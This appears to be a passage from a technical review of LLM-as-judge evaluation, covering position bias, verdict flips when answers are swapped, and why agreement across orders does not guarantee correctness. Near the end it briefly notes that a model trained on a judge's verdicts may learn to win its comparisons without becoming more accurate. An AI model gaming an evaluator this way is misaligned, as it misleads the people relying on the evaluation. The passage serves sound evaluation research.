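The earlier split into content and slot parts also works for log-odds. The content part, θ, is a quarter of the sum of the log-odds from the two orders, and the slot part, β, is a quarter of their difference. A single order reveals only θ + β, so a strong answer in a bad slot can look the same as a weak answer in a good one. This is the formal reason for running both orders. The result holds even if the judge can declare ties, because the probability of a tie cancels out of the ratio.

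The proof requires the judge's probabilities, not just its verdicts, and assumes that order is the judge's only bias and affects all pairs equally. When the judge returns only verdicts, the method has to pool evidence from many swapped pairs. For the three judges on news summaries, it estimated the position effect β at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ignoring ties, these estimates imply that Claude would pick the first of two evenly matched summaries about 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and DeepSeek 45%.

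The paper calls DeepSeek effectively unaffected by position because the uncertainty range around its estimated bias includes zero. However, its uneven flips suggest a small but real preference for one position. The method may also understate large biases. In a simulation, it estimated β as 0.01 for a judge with no bias, but as only 1.40 for a judge whose true β was 2.0.

A constant shift and a set of locks predict different patterns. A constant shift, β, causes flips mainly on close pairs, where a small shift can change the winner, and it always favors the same slot. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the bias was volatile, which is hard to reconcile with one β per judge, so it is safer to estimate β separately for each kind of task.

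### Estimating error without known answers

If random errors cause flips, the flip rate should indicate how often a judge is wrong, even without an answer key. Suppose a judge errs independently with the same probability ε on every verdict. It is right in both orders with probability (1 − ε)², wrong in both with probability ε², and flips with probability 2ε(1 − ε). If the judge is right more often than not, we can then calculate ε from the observed flip rate.

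Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, builds on this idea by comparing every text in a set with every other. Each text gains a point for winning in both orders, loses a point for losing in both, and scores zero if the verdict flips. If there is a true ranking and the judge makes no errors, the scores of N texts are exactly N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. Errors disturb this even spacing, so Li measures the disturbance for sets of different sizes and finds the error rate ε that best reproduces it in simulations. A second version uses repeated comparisons to estimate separate error rates for when the better text comes first and when it comes second.

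Li applied the method to six models and five kinds of text, with 100 examples of each. The estimated error was between 20% and 50% for paragraphs of random words, where there is little reason to prefer one over another. It was mostly below 20% for advertising slogans, short poems and scientific abstracts. Three small changes to the prompt changed the estimates by 35% to 39% of their value on average.

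For ChatGPT judging poems, the estimated error was 13.0%, which should produce flips on about 23% of pairs, but the actual flip rate was 39%. Using separate error rates of 15.5% when the better poem came first and 10.0% when it came second does not explain the gap, since these rates also imply flips on only about 22% of pairs. The gap probably exists because errors are more common on some pairs than on others. Flips between poems of similar rank barely change the scores, so a method that fits the scores will miss many of them.

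The assumption of independent errors matters even more. Take the judge with r = 0.50, w = 0.20, f = 0.20 and s = 0.10. Its flip rate of 30% implies an error rate of 18% under the simple formula, but its true error rate, averaged over both orders, is 35%. If its errors were independent, as the formula assumes, it would be wrong in both orders on only 3% of pairs. It is wrong in both on 20%, because whatever misleads it in one order usually misleads it in the other. Li's ranking method cannot detect such errors either. A judge that always preferred the longer text would rank the whole set with perfect consistency, so its estimated error would be zero.

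## Whether agreement across orders means a correct judgment

When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, this shows only that reversing the order did not change its choice on that pair. Auditors often call such a verdict genuine or correct. "Genuine" usually means that something about the answers decided the verdict, but a judge can also pick the same answer twice by chance. Even a verdict that depends on the answers is correct only if it depends on the right things about them.

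### Accuracy on stable and flipping pairs

The most direct evidence that verdicts are more often correct when they agree across orders comes from *Will the Judge Flip?*, which ran four small judges (three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B) on the same 534 JudgeBench pairs. The judges' original-order verdicts were correct on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap and on 47–51% of the pairs where it flipped.

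The gap suggests that flips mark weak judgments, but only the 60–69% accuracy on consistent pairs is evidence of the judges' skill. A judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracies on flipping pairs in the two orders must sum to 100%. If it scores 47% in one order, it scores 53% in the other. The 47–51% therefore doesn't measure skill, whereas accuracy on the consistent pairs could have been 50% or lower.

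Even the least stable judge, Qwen3-1.7B, beat chance on its stable pairs. It flipped on 50.4% of pairs, almost exactly as often as a judge choosing at random would. But it was right on about 60% or more of its 265 stable pairs, and a random judge would do that well only about once in a thousand tries. Its stable verdicts therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though 31–40% of them are wrong.

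To control for random variation, the study repeated the original order on 100 pairs chosen in advance. This changed none of the four judges' verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge, so order must have caused these flips. But because the judges ran deterministically, the control cannot rule out that some of the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were guesses.

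The study's main aim was to predict flips without making the second call. It trained a simple classifier on each judge's internal activations, recorded just before the verdict in the original order. Given one flipping pair and one stable pair, the classifier gave the flipping pair the higher risk 62–85% of the time. It did better than a combination of the judge's stated confidence, verdict probabilities and choice, and the lengths of the answers. Such a classifier could help an auditor decide which pairs need a second call, but a pair with a low predicted risk may still get the same wrong verdict twice, because the classifier predicts sensitivity to order rather than error.

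### Equal agreement, unequal accuracy

If agreement were good evidence of correctness, judges with similar agreement rates should be about equally accurate on the pairs where they give the same verdict in both orders. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,483 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a reasoning question, and reports strict accuracy and agreement rates for many judges. Dividing strict accuracy by the agreement rate gives each judge's accuracy on the pairs where its verdicts agree, shown in the last column below.

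| Judge | Agreement rate | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| J4R-Qwen-Inst-7B | 73.6% | 41.6% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72.8% | 43.8% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 45.3% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 73.5% | 47.3% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9% | 58.5% | 80% |
| J4R-CJ-7B | 81.0% | 45.0% | 56% |
| o1 | 87.5% | 73.1% | 84% |

The first five judges give the same verdict in both orders on about 73% of pairs, yet their accuracy on those pairs ranges from 57% to 80%. J4R-CJ-7B, which Xu and colleagues trained to resist position bias, is consistent more often than DeepSeek-R1, but its consistent verdicts are correct far less often. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out accuracy for newer models either.

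Training can raise a judge's agreement rate without making agreement a better sign of correctness. Xu and colleagues trained an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, on pairs shown in both orders, rewarding correct verdicts and comparing results across the two orders. On JudgeBench, the agreement rate rose from 68.9% to 81.1% and strict accuracy from 49.1% to 56.9%, but the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders also rose, from 19.7% to 24.3%. On balance, the training replaced flips with both stable correct verdicts and stable errors. Accuracy on agreed pairs was 71% before training and 70% after.

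### Errors that survive eight orders

A judge can easily pass a single swap by luck. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder test. Each model answered 1,700 multiple-choice questions from graduate-level subjects and law exams, with between 4 and 32 options per question. It answered every question eight times, with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. A model that guessed at random among four options would pick the same one all eight times on only about 1 question in 16,000.

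The models included six general language models and two versions of JEV, the typed decision model from earlier sections. The table shows how often each model chose the same option all eight times, how often that option was right, and how much using the model's most frequent choice as its answer improved accuracy over an average single presentation.

| Model | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Gain from voting |
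|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, two versions | 58–59% | 62–63% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.9% | 78.5% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 46.0% | 81.8% | 4.1 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.0% | 82.2% | 5.6 points |

More than a third of JEV's unanimous answers were wrong. For the six language models, the share was between 18% and 22%. Voting could not fix these errors, because every vote was for the same wrong option. It also could not help on more than half of the law questions where JEV changed its choice, because none of its eight choices was correct.

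Answers that agreed across orders were still somewhat more likely to be correct. JEV was right about 50% of the time in a single presentation, and its unanimous answers across orders were right 12 or 13 percentage points more often. Repeating the original order eight times was a much weaker test. JEV then gave unanimous answers to about 84% of the questions, but only 54–55% of those answers were right. Varying the order removed more errors than repetition did but left more questions unsettled.

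As Song and colleagues point out, a persistent error is not in itself evidence of order bias, because the model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Each option kept its label when it moved, so one kind of presentation bias, a preference for a particular label, could also produce the same answer in all eight orders.

A larger set of results concerns agreement between repeated answers in the same order. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times on each assigned question, using hard multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics. Ding measured the correlation between the share of the 50 answers that matched the majority and whether the majority was right. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models and question types, where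 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so agreement was a positive but weak predictor of correctness.

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but its consistent answers were among the most likely to be wrong. On the science questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate overall.

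Some of this false confidence came from the order of the options, which a swap would have caught. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1's majority choice kept the same content on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Models from different developers shared other errors. In a small comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. This fits the earlier finding that the errors of AI juries are correlated.

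Several things limit how far these results apply to current judges. The GPT-4.1 models do not reason at length before answering, and Ding acknowledges that a few of the science questions may have wrong answer keys. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyzes the same data, adds that the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of a model they used. The main lesson, that repeated agreement can come from a stable mistake as easily as from knowledge, does not depend on the exact rates.

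### Biases that move with the answer

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their length, formatting or tone, or any trace of the models that wrote them. A judge that prefers long answers, tidy headings or answers from its own model family (known as self-preference) will therefore pick the same answer in both orders. Detecting such a bias takes a different experiment, which changes the suspect feature and keeps the substance of the answer fixed.

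Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ran an experiment of this kind on a fault they call echo, in which a model continues past its final answer by repeating earlier text. They added echo to one answer in each of 500 pairs of answers to reasoning tasks by appending the question and answer three times. The judge was OpenAI's o3. The table shows the results for pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

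| Change to the pair | How often o3 preferred answer A |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Echo added to answer A | 29% |
| Echo added to answer B | 81% |

The repeated text did not affect whether either answer was correct, but moving it from B to A lowered A's win rate by 52 points. Swapping the order would not reveal this preference because the repeated text moves with the answer. The audit would count many of the resulting verdicts as stable choices based on content, and the repeated text is part of an answer's content.

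When exactly one answer was right, the effect of echo on the win rate shrank to 7 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero but extended to 21 points. o3 seems to have relied on echo mainly when the answers did not differ in correctness. This is reassuring for benchmarks such as JudgeBench, where exactly one answer is right, but less so for preference data, where both answers may be acceptable. A weak judge may also rely on echo when only one answer is right, because it may be unable to tell which one.

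A bias of this kind can also lead to the right choice. In Remeli and Hardt's data, answers with echo tended to be wrong, so a judge that disliked echo would often pick the better answer. They used pairwise verdicts to rank models on five benchmarks, and the rankings mostly matched those based on accuracy. Correcting for style and self-preference barely changed the rankings, even though nearly 60% of the comparisons were between two correct answers or two incorrect ones.

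The match depends on the link between an answer's appearance and its quality. If a developer trains a model to win comparisons, the model may learn to stop repeating itself without becoming more accurate. The judge's preference for less repetitive answers would then no longer favor correct ones. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained this way.

### Stable choices that break the judge's instructions

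Disliking repeated text is arguably good judgment. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity because its instructions allow only one correct verdict for each pair. The prompt lists five criteria and states, for each one, which answer is better or that the two are equal. The judge does not read the answers themselves. An answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must reply that the result is undetermined. The prompt forbids choosing the answer that is better on more criteria.

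Suppose answer A is better on three of five criteria, answer B is better on one, and they are equal on the other. A majority rule would choose A, but the correct verdict is "undetermined".

Pan and colleagues tested six open-weight models with their reasoning modes switched off. The models could apply the simple parts of the rule. All six correctly judged all 2,855 control pairs, which had either a clear winner or full equality, in both orders. But on 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

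Swapping the answers separated two kinds of error. The six models chose the same slot in both orders in 855 pairs of verdicts and the same answer in 577. All 577 stable choices favored the answer that won more criteria, although the prompt had banned choosing on that basis. When the two answers won equal numbers of criteria, no model chose the same answer in both orders.

All 577 choices were wrong by design, because any winner on these pairs is an error. More importantly, the errors that survived the swap all followed the same forbidden rule. The swap detected verdicts that depended on position, but not those that depended on the wrong use of content. The 577 cases are not independent, because the same pairs recur across models, and they do not show how the models reached their verdicts internally.

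Models that reason before answering follow the rule much better. In a similar test with reasoning on, three models broke it in 2 of 9,720 judgments. When GPT-6.1 Sol read actual answers with the rule in its prompt, it named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt listed the criteria but did not explain how to resolve conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 and gave no reason for favoring one criterion over another in 119 of those. Current judges may be good at following stated rules but still fill gaps in the instructions with their own rules, and a consistent choice does not show whether the user would accept those rules.

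### Why the agreed pairs are easier

Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on JudgeBench and on three benchmarks that require less reasoning, and found a clear drop in agreement across orders as the task became harder. They conclude that judges are guessing on hard reasoning questions, but a preference for one slot could explain the drop equally well.

Other studies show the same pattern. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, three of the four judges flipped on 17–19% of MT-bench pairs and 32–40% of JudgeBench pairs. In the multiple-choice test by Song and colleagues, JEV changed its choice at least once on 28–31% of the easy graduate-level questions and 61–63% of the hard ones. Shi and colleagues found that agreement also varies with the gap in quality between the answers.

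Discarding flips therefore leaves an easier set of pairs than the one the audit began with. JEV's results on two collections of questions show how much this can matter. Song and colleagues also tested JEV on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test on which JEV does much better than on the main collection. The last row below is a calculation for an imaginary test with equal numbers of questions from each collection. The figures are approximate.

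| Questions | Accuracy in one presentation | Unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| MMLU-Pro | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Equal mixture | 68% | 73% | 80% |

In the mixture, JEV's unanimous answers are right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for all its answers. The easier questions make up half of the test but 60% of the unanimous answers. On the harder half, unanimous answers are right 63% of the time, so the 80% figure greatly overstates their reliability there.

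As the earlier formula shows, leaving out flips raises the score of a judge that beats chance, even if all pairs are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, the judge's accuracy on the pairs that matter most can also be much lower than its overall score. An auditor with difficulty labels can check for this by calculating accuracy on agreed pairs separately for easy and hard questions.

### When agreement is still a useful filter

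If a judge does better than chance, removing the comparisons where its verdict changes with the order leaves a set with a lower error rate. That is enough for the filter to be useful, even though it doesn't prove that each remaining verdict is correct.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tests a broader filter for panels of judges. It gives each panel decision a risk score without using the known answers. The score combines the panel's uncertainty, how much individual judges differ from the rest of the panel, and, where the data allow, sensitivity to changes such as swapping the answers or rewording the criteria. Keeping only the half of decisions with the lowest scores raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 points across five benchmarks and five ways of combining votes.

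In one of their examples, every judge on the panel chose the same answer to an item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, although people had preferred the other answer. The unanimous vote gave no reason to suspect an error, but the method marked the item for review because its estimated sensitivity to answer order was at the top of the scale.

The benefit of a both-order filter depends on how many of a judge's errors are unstable. If a coin toss settles each flip, half of the flips become errors. The share of errors that the swap can expose is then

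½(f + s) / [w + ½(f + s)].

Discarding flips removes about 49% of DeepSeek-R1's expected errors in the table above, but only 21% of J4R-CJ-7B's. JEV flipped on 95 of the 1,850 pairs in an earlier test and was right about 90% of the time, so discarding its flips would remove roughly a quarter of its expected errors. A judge that never flips may still make errors, but swapping the order exposes none of them. As position bias shrinks in newer judges, agreement across orders becomes more common and less useful for finding the errors that remain.

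Agreement can also save money without being evidence that an answer is correct. Ding simulated a rule that stops collecting answers once a consensus appears. On average, the rule used 60% fewer answers than always collecting 50, and the majority was wrong just as often, because further answers would rarely have changed the majority, whether or not it was right.

Before accepting verdicts because they agree in both orders, a user should measure the judge's accuracy on the agreed pairs in a labeled sample. The sample should resemble the pairs the judge will see, including the hard ones. Whether the remaining error rate is acceptable depends on the purpose. DeepSeek-R1's 20% error rate might be tolerable for comparing two models over thousands of questions, provided the errors do not favor one of them, but it would be too high for approving a single medical answer. The labeled sample also needs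 renewing if the answers come from a model that is learning from the judge's verdicts, because the model could learn to produce whatever the judge prefers in both orders. The agreement rate could then stay high while accuracy fell.

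## Comparing judges that agree with themselves at different rates

Accuracy on agreed pairs shows how far to trust one judge's verdict when it is the same in both orders. It is a poor way to choose between two judges, because each judge agrees with itself on a different set of pairs. Suppose judges X and Y compare the same 1,000 pairs in both orders.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 700 | 540 |
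| Wrong in both orders | 250 | 60 |
| Flips | 50 | 400 |
| Strict accuracy | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| Order-averaged accuracy | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy on agreed pairs | 73.7% | 90.0% |

X scores 16 points higher than Y on strict accuracy, but Y scores about 16 points higher on agreed pairs and 1.5 points higher on order-averaged accuracy. All three scores come from the same verdicts. X gives a stable verdict on nearly every pair and is wrong on a quarter of them, while Y leaves 400 pairs unsettled but makes only 60 stable errors. Which judge is better depends on what happens to the unsettled pairs.

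### The value of an unsettled pair

Let v be the value of a flip, on a scale where a stable right verdict is worth 1 and a stable wrong verdict is worth 0. A judge's score is then

r + v(f + s).

Strict accuracy sets v at 0, and order-averaged accuracy sets it at ½. Other uses call for other values.

| What happens to a flipped pair | v | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as an error | 0 | 70.0% | 54.0% |
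| A coin toss settles it | 0.5 | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| A reviewer who is right 80% of the time settles it, at a cost of 0.1 per pair | 0.7 | 73.5% | 82.0% |
| A perfect reviewer settles it at no cost | 1 | 75.0% | 94.0% |

X and Y tie when 0.70 + 0.05v = 0.54 + 0.40v, which gives v = 0.16/0.35, or about 0.46. X is the better judge below that value, and Y is better above it.

Some users leave unsettled pairs alone. For them, v depends on how much harm an error does. If a right verdict gains 1, an unsettled pair gains nothing and a wrong verdict loses L, the equivalent value is v = L/(1 + L). When an error loses as much as a right verdict gains, v is ½ and Y is slightly better. X is better only if an error loses less than about 84% of what a right verdict gains.

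If one judge has more pairs right in both orders and fewer pairs wrong in both orders than another, it ranks higher at every value of v from 0 to 1. The first count decides the ranking at v = 0, the second decides it at v = 1, and the scores change linearly in between. X and Y change places because X has more pairs right in both orders than Y, but also more pairs wrong in both orders.

The free and perfect reviewer is a limiting case. It would give a score of 100% even to a judge that always picks the first slot, because that judge would flip on every pair and the reviewer would decide them all. A realistic v is net of the cost of the review. v may also differ between judges. If X flips only on the 50 hardest pairs, a reviewer may do worse on those than on Y's 400, and the user would need to measure v separately on a sample of each judge's flips.

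Accuracy on agreed pairs covers a different set of pairs for each judge, 950 for X and 600 for Y, so no single value of v produces it. Dropping the flips has the same effect as crediting each one with the judge's accuracy on its other pairs, which is 0.737 for X and 0.90 for Y. A judge that chose the same answer in both orders on only ten easy pairs out of 1,000, and was right on all ten, would score 100%.

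### Strict accuracy in a study of research forecasts

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, and asked which idea would do better on a particular benchmark. The correct answers came from public leaderboards. The main test has 869 pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right idea in both orders. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% without fine-tuning and 77.1% after fine-tuning on labeled pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

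Strict accuracy r does not determine the flip rate, so order-averaged accuracy could be anything from r to (1 + r)/2. For GPT-5 that range is 61.1% to 80.6%. The range for the fine-tuned model is narrower, because Mule and colleagues report that their trained models give the same verdict in both orders on more than 85% of pairs. At most 15% of pairs are therefore flips, each worth half a point, which puts the model's order-averaged accuracy between 77.1% and 84.6%. The ranges overlap, so from these figures GPT-5 could still be the more accurate judge when each pair is run once in a random order.

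An appendix gives the number of pairs on which each model reached the same verdict in both orders. This was 89.0% of pairs for GPT-5 and 94.4% for the fine-tuned model. The order-averaged figures in the table are calculated from the published counts, assuming that every model gave a readable verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Strict | Agreement | Order-averaged | On agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
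| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 29.1% | 55.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.0% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 89.0% | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 87.6% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on labels | 77.1% | 94.4% | 79.9% | 81.7% |

The fine-tuned model beats GPT-5 however much credit a user gives a flip, because it is right in both orders more often (77.1% against 61.1%) and wrong in both less often (17.3% against 27.9%). The study's main conclusion therefore holds, although the model's lead falls from 16 points on strict accuracy to 13 when flips earn half credit.

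The two untrained models, Llama and Qwen, differ in the same way as X and Y. Llama leads by 10 points on strict accuracy, while Qwen leads by 11 on agreed pairs. Qwen is also 1.5 points ahead on order-averaged accuracy, but that gap is small enough to be chance. The two models tie when v, the value of a flip, is 0.43, close to the 0.46 in the invented example. The ranking of the two best models also depends on v. The version of Qwen trained by reinforcement learning is slightly more accurate on agreed pairs, but it overtakes the version fine-tuned on labels only if v is above 0.64.

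Untrained Qwen is slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on agreed pairs, at 69.2% to 68.7%. Mule and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable because the number of pairs differs, with 253 for Qwen and 773 for GPT-5. The mix of hard and easy pairs explains little of the result. The study sorts pairs into three tiers by how far apart the ideas' benchmark results were. Weighting GPT-5's accuracy in each tier by the share of Qwen's agreed pairs in that tier gives 68.8%, nearly the same as its original 68.7%. GPT-5's advantage is that it gives the same answer in both orders on three times as many pairs, at about the same accuracy.

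Dropping flipped verdicts can also distort a ranking of the ideas. Mule and colleagues ranked the ideas on each leaderboard by number of wins, ignoring comparisons where the verdict flipped. They point out that a judge that flipped on every pair would leave all the ideas tied for first, and would then get a perfect score for finding the best one. They excluded leaderboards where all the ideas tied, but some of the problem remained. Untrained Qwen found the best idea on 40% of the remaining leaderboards, compared with 35% for GPT-5.

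#### The wrong guessing level

Mule and colleagues put the guessing level at 25%, and describe the untrained models as close to it in one place and well below it in another. But the score expected from guessing is half the rate at which a judge agrees with itself, which is 25% for a judge that tosses a coin and zero for one that always picks the same slot. For untrained Qwen, guessing would give 14.6%, and it scored 20.1%, more than 5 points higher.

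The mistake matters more on the study's second test set, which covers fields outside language processing. Untrained Qwen's strict accuracy there was 3.55%, about what an uninformed judge with an almost total preference for one slot would score. When Mule and colleagues used the same test set to rank ideas, the model gave consistent verdicts on only 5.35% of pairs, and an uninformed judge would get about half of those right, or 2.7% of all pairs. Comparing 3.55% with 25% instead makes it look as if the model reliably prefers the worse idea.

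*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same task, used the strict rule with a guessing level of 50%. It tested models on 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. With a system that retrieved related papers, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and the paper describes this score as no better than random guessing. That description would fit a model that never changes its answer when the order is reversed. If GPT-4.1 agreed with itself on 80% of pairs, guessing would give only 40%, and the model's order-averaged accuracy would be 61.9%. Without the agreement rate, we know only that its order-averaged accuracy is between 51.9% and 76.0%.

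Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 certainly raised its order-averaged accuracy, by at least about one point. The fine-tuned system's strict accuracy was 77%, so its order-averaged accuracy is at least that high, while the original model's is at most 76.0%. In general, a higher strict accuracy guarantees a higher order-averaged accuracy only if it exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the weaker judge's strict accuracy. Mule and colleagues report a strict accuracy of 67.5% on Wen's data, 16 points above GPT-4.1's 51.4%. That lead does not guarantee a higher order-averaged accuracy, because GPT-4.1's could be as high as 75.7%.

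Wen and colleagues also compared their system with human experts on 45 pairs. The system was right on 64.4%, and majority votes of five researchers were right on 48.9%. The paper describes swapping the order for the models but not for the researchers. If the strict rule applied to the system here too, the system was marked wrong whenever its answer changed with the order, while the researchers faced no such test. That difference would have put the system at a disadvantage, so it could not explain the system's lead of seven pairs.

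### Putting two judges on the same footing

The easiest remedy is to publish r, w, f and s for every judge. A reader can then calculate the score for any v, check whether one judge scores higher at every v, and see whether the flips favor one slot. Mule and colleagues' counts allow most of this, but they don't separate first-slot from second-slot flips.

Totals still do not show whether two judges are right and wrong on the same pairs. Suppose all 50 of X's flips fall among the 400 pairs on which Y flips. Both judges are then stable on the other 600 pairs. Y is right on 90% of those, but X's accuracy on them could be anything from 58% to 100%, depending on how many of its 250 errors are among them. The table shows one possibility.

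| | X right | X wrong | X flips | Y right | Y wrong | Y flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 pairs that both settle | 540 | 60 | 0 | 540 | 60 | 0 |
| 400 pairs on which Y flips | 160 | 190 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

In this case the judges are equally accurate on the pairs where both are stable. The gap between 73.7% and 90.0% comes entirely from 350 pairs where X is stable and Y flips, and X is wrong on more than half of those. If each flip is scored as a coin toss, X is right on 185 of the 400 pairs where Y flips, and Y is right on 200. That 15-pair difference accounts for all of Y's lead in order-averaged accuracy.

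Comparing judges only on the pairs that both settle is fairer because it scores them on the same material, and it requires only a file of verdicts for each pair. But it ignores every pair that either judge leaves unsettled. In the table, it would produce a tie even though X is worse than a coin toss on the difficult pairs. The shared pairs also tend to be easy ones, for the reasons given in the previous section. Adding a third judge shrinks the set further. Including untrained Qwen would leave at most 29% of the forecasting pairs and change the scores of all the other judges.

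#### Equal coverage

The auditor can also compare the same number of verdicts from each judge by ranking X's verdicts by confidence, keeping the top 600 and comparing their accuracy with Y's 90%. Confidence could be, for example, the probability a judge gives to its chosen answer, averaged over the two orders. If X's errors are mostly low-confidence verdicts, X may match or beat Y. If its confidence is unrelated to correctness, X will stay at about 74%.

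Coin tosses on 350 of Y's flips can also raise Y to X's coverage of 950 pairs. Y then gets about 715 right, or 75.3%, compared with 73.7% for X. A judge may be more accurate at one coverage and less accurate at another, so the fairest report gives accuracy at every coverage users might want. Unlike the comparison on shared pairs, a comparison at equal coverage lets each judge answer its own selection of pairs. That suits a user who will let the judge abstain, but the two selections may be quite different.

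This comparison excludes judges that return only verdicts, because their stable verdicts cannot be ranked by confidence. Calling such a judge repeatedly could provide a rough ranking if its verdicts vary. The auditor should also choose the confidence threshold on separate data, because tuning it on the test pairs would inflate the judge's measured accuracy.

With probabilities, no cutoff is needed. Mule and colleagues average each model's probabilities over the two orders and calculate the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The score includes every pair, even the flips, and penalizes overconfidence, so a judge that usually picks the right answer can still do badly. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Untrained Qwen scored 0.251, untrained Llama 0.269, and the version of Qwen fine-tuned on labels 0.168. On this measure, untrained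 Qwen is no more useful than a constant 50%, even though it is right on 69% of the pairs where it agrees with itself.

### Estimating a judge's sensitivity without its position bias

All these comparisons leave position bias in the verdicts, but a statistical model can estimate the bias and remove it. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competing language model a score and makes the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their scores. Some recent versions multiply that difference by a sensitivity estimated separately for each judge. A judge with high sensitivity responds strongly to small differences in quality. Developers often treat judges with low sensitivity as unreliable and give them less weight.

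Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that position bias can make a judge look insensitive. Their model adds a position term:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ(s₁ − s₂) + β.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the models that wrote the first and second answers, γ is the judge's sensitivity, and β is its preference for the first slot. (This β is the whole shift in log-odds, twice the β in *BayesJudge*.) When two answers are equally good, the judge picks the first slot with probability p, and its net first-slot preference is D = p − (1 − p). D is 1 if the judge always picks the first slot and −1 if it always picks the second.

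Running both orders and averaging the results removes the judge's bias towards one position, but it does not restore the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, so being first multiplies an answer's odds by 9. Suppose also that answer A is slightly better than B, so the same judge without position bias would pick A 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1.

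- With A first, the odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, and the judge picks A 93.1% of the time.
- With A second, the odds are 1.5/9, or 1 to 6, and the judge picks A 14.3% of the time.
- The average is 53.7%.

The averaged verdicts favor the right answer, but at a rate well below 60%. Probabilities near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so a difference in quality changes them less than it changes a probability near 50%. On the log-odds scale, the preference for A falls from 0.405 to 0.148, about 36% of its true size.

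The general formula follows from the slope of the averaged probability at equal quality. Without position bias, that slope is γ/4. With it, the slope in each order is γp(1 − p), and so is the average. The ratio between them is

4p(1 − p) = 1 − D².

For the judge above, D is 0.8 and the ratio is 0.36. The formula is exact when the two answers are equally good and a good approximation when most pairs are close in quality. Because D is squared, small biases lower apparent sensitivity only slightly, by 4% when D is 0.2. The loss can be larger when the orders are unbalanced. In one of Liu and colleagues' calculations, a judge with a β of 1 sees the better answer first only 40% of the time, and its apparent sensitivity falls to 0.53 of the true value, compared with the 0.79 that the formula gives for balanced orders.

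The same effect lowers order-averaged accuracy. On pairs like A and B, the biased judge scores 53.7% and the unbiased judge 60%, although they respond equally to quality. A user who takes a single verdict per pair will get 53.7% accuracy from the biased judge, so that figure still matters to them. The 60% is relevant if the user can remove the bias afterwards by combining many verdicts in a model.

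#### What the correction changed

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 65,208 existing judgments from four datasets. The largest dataset, In-House, has 18 judges and 990 questions. The team used 594 of the questions to estimate the judges' position effects and the competing models' scores. They used 198 others to estimate each judge's sensitivity with and without the position term. The ratio of the two estimates was usable for 15 judges and closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Including the position term raised the sensitivity estimate for 14 of the 15, including Llama-4-Scout, whose estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

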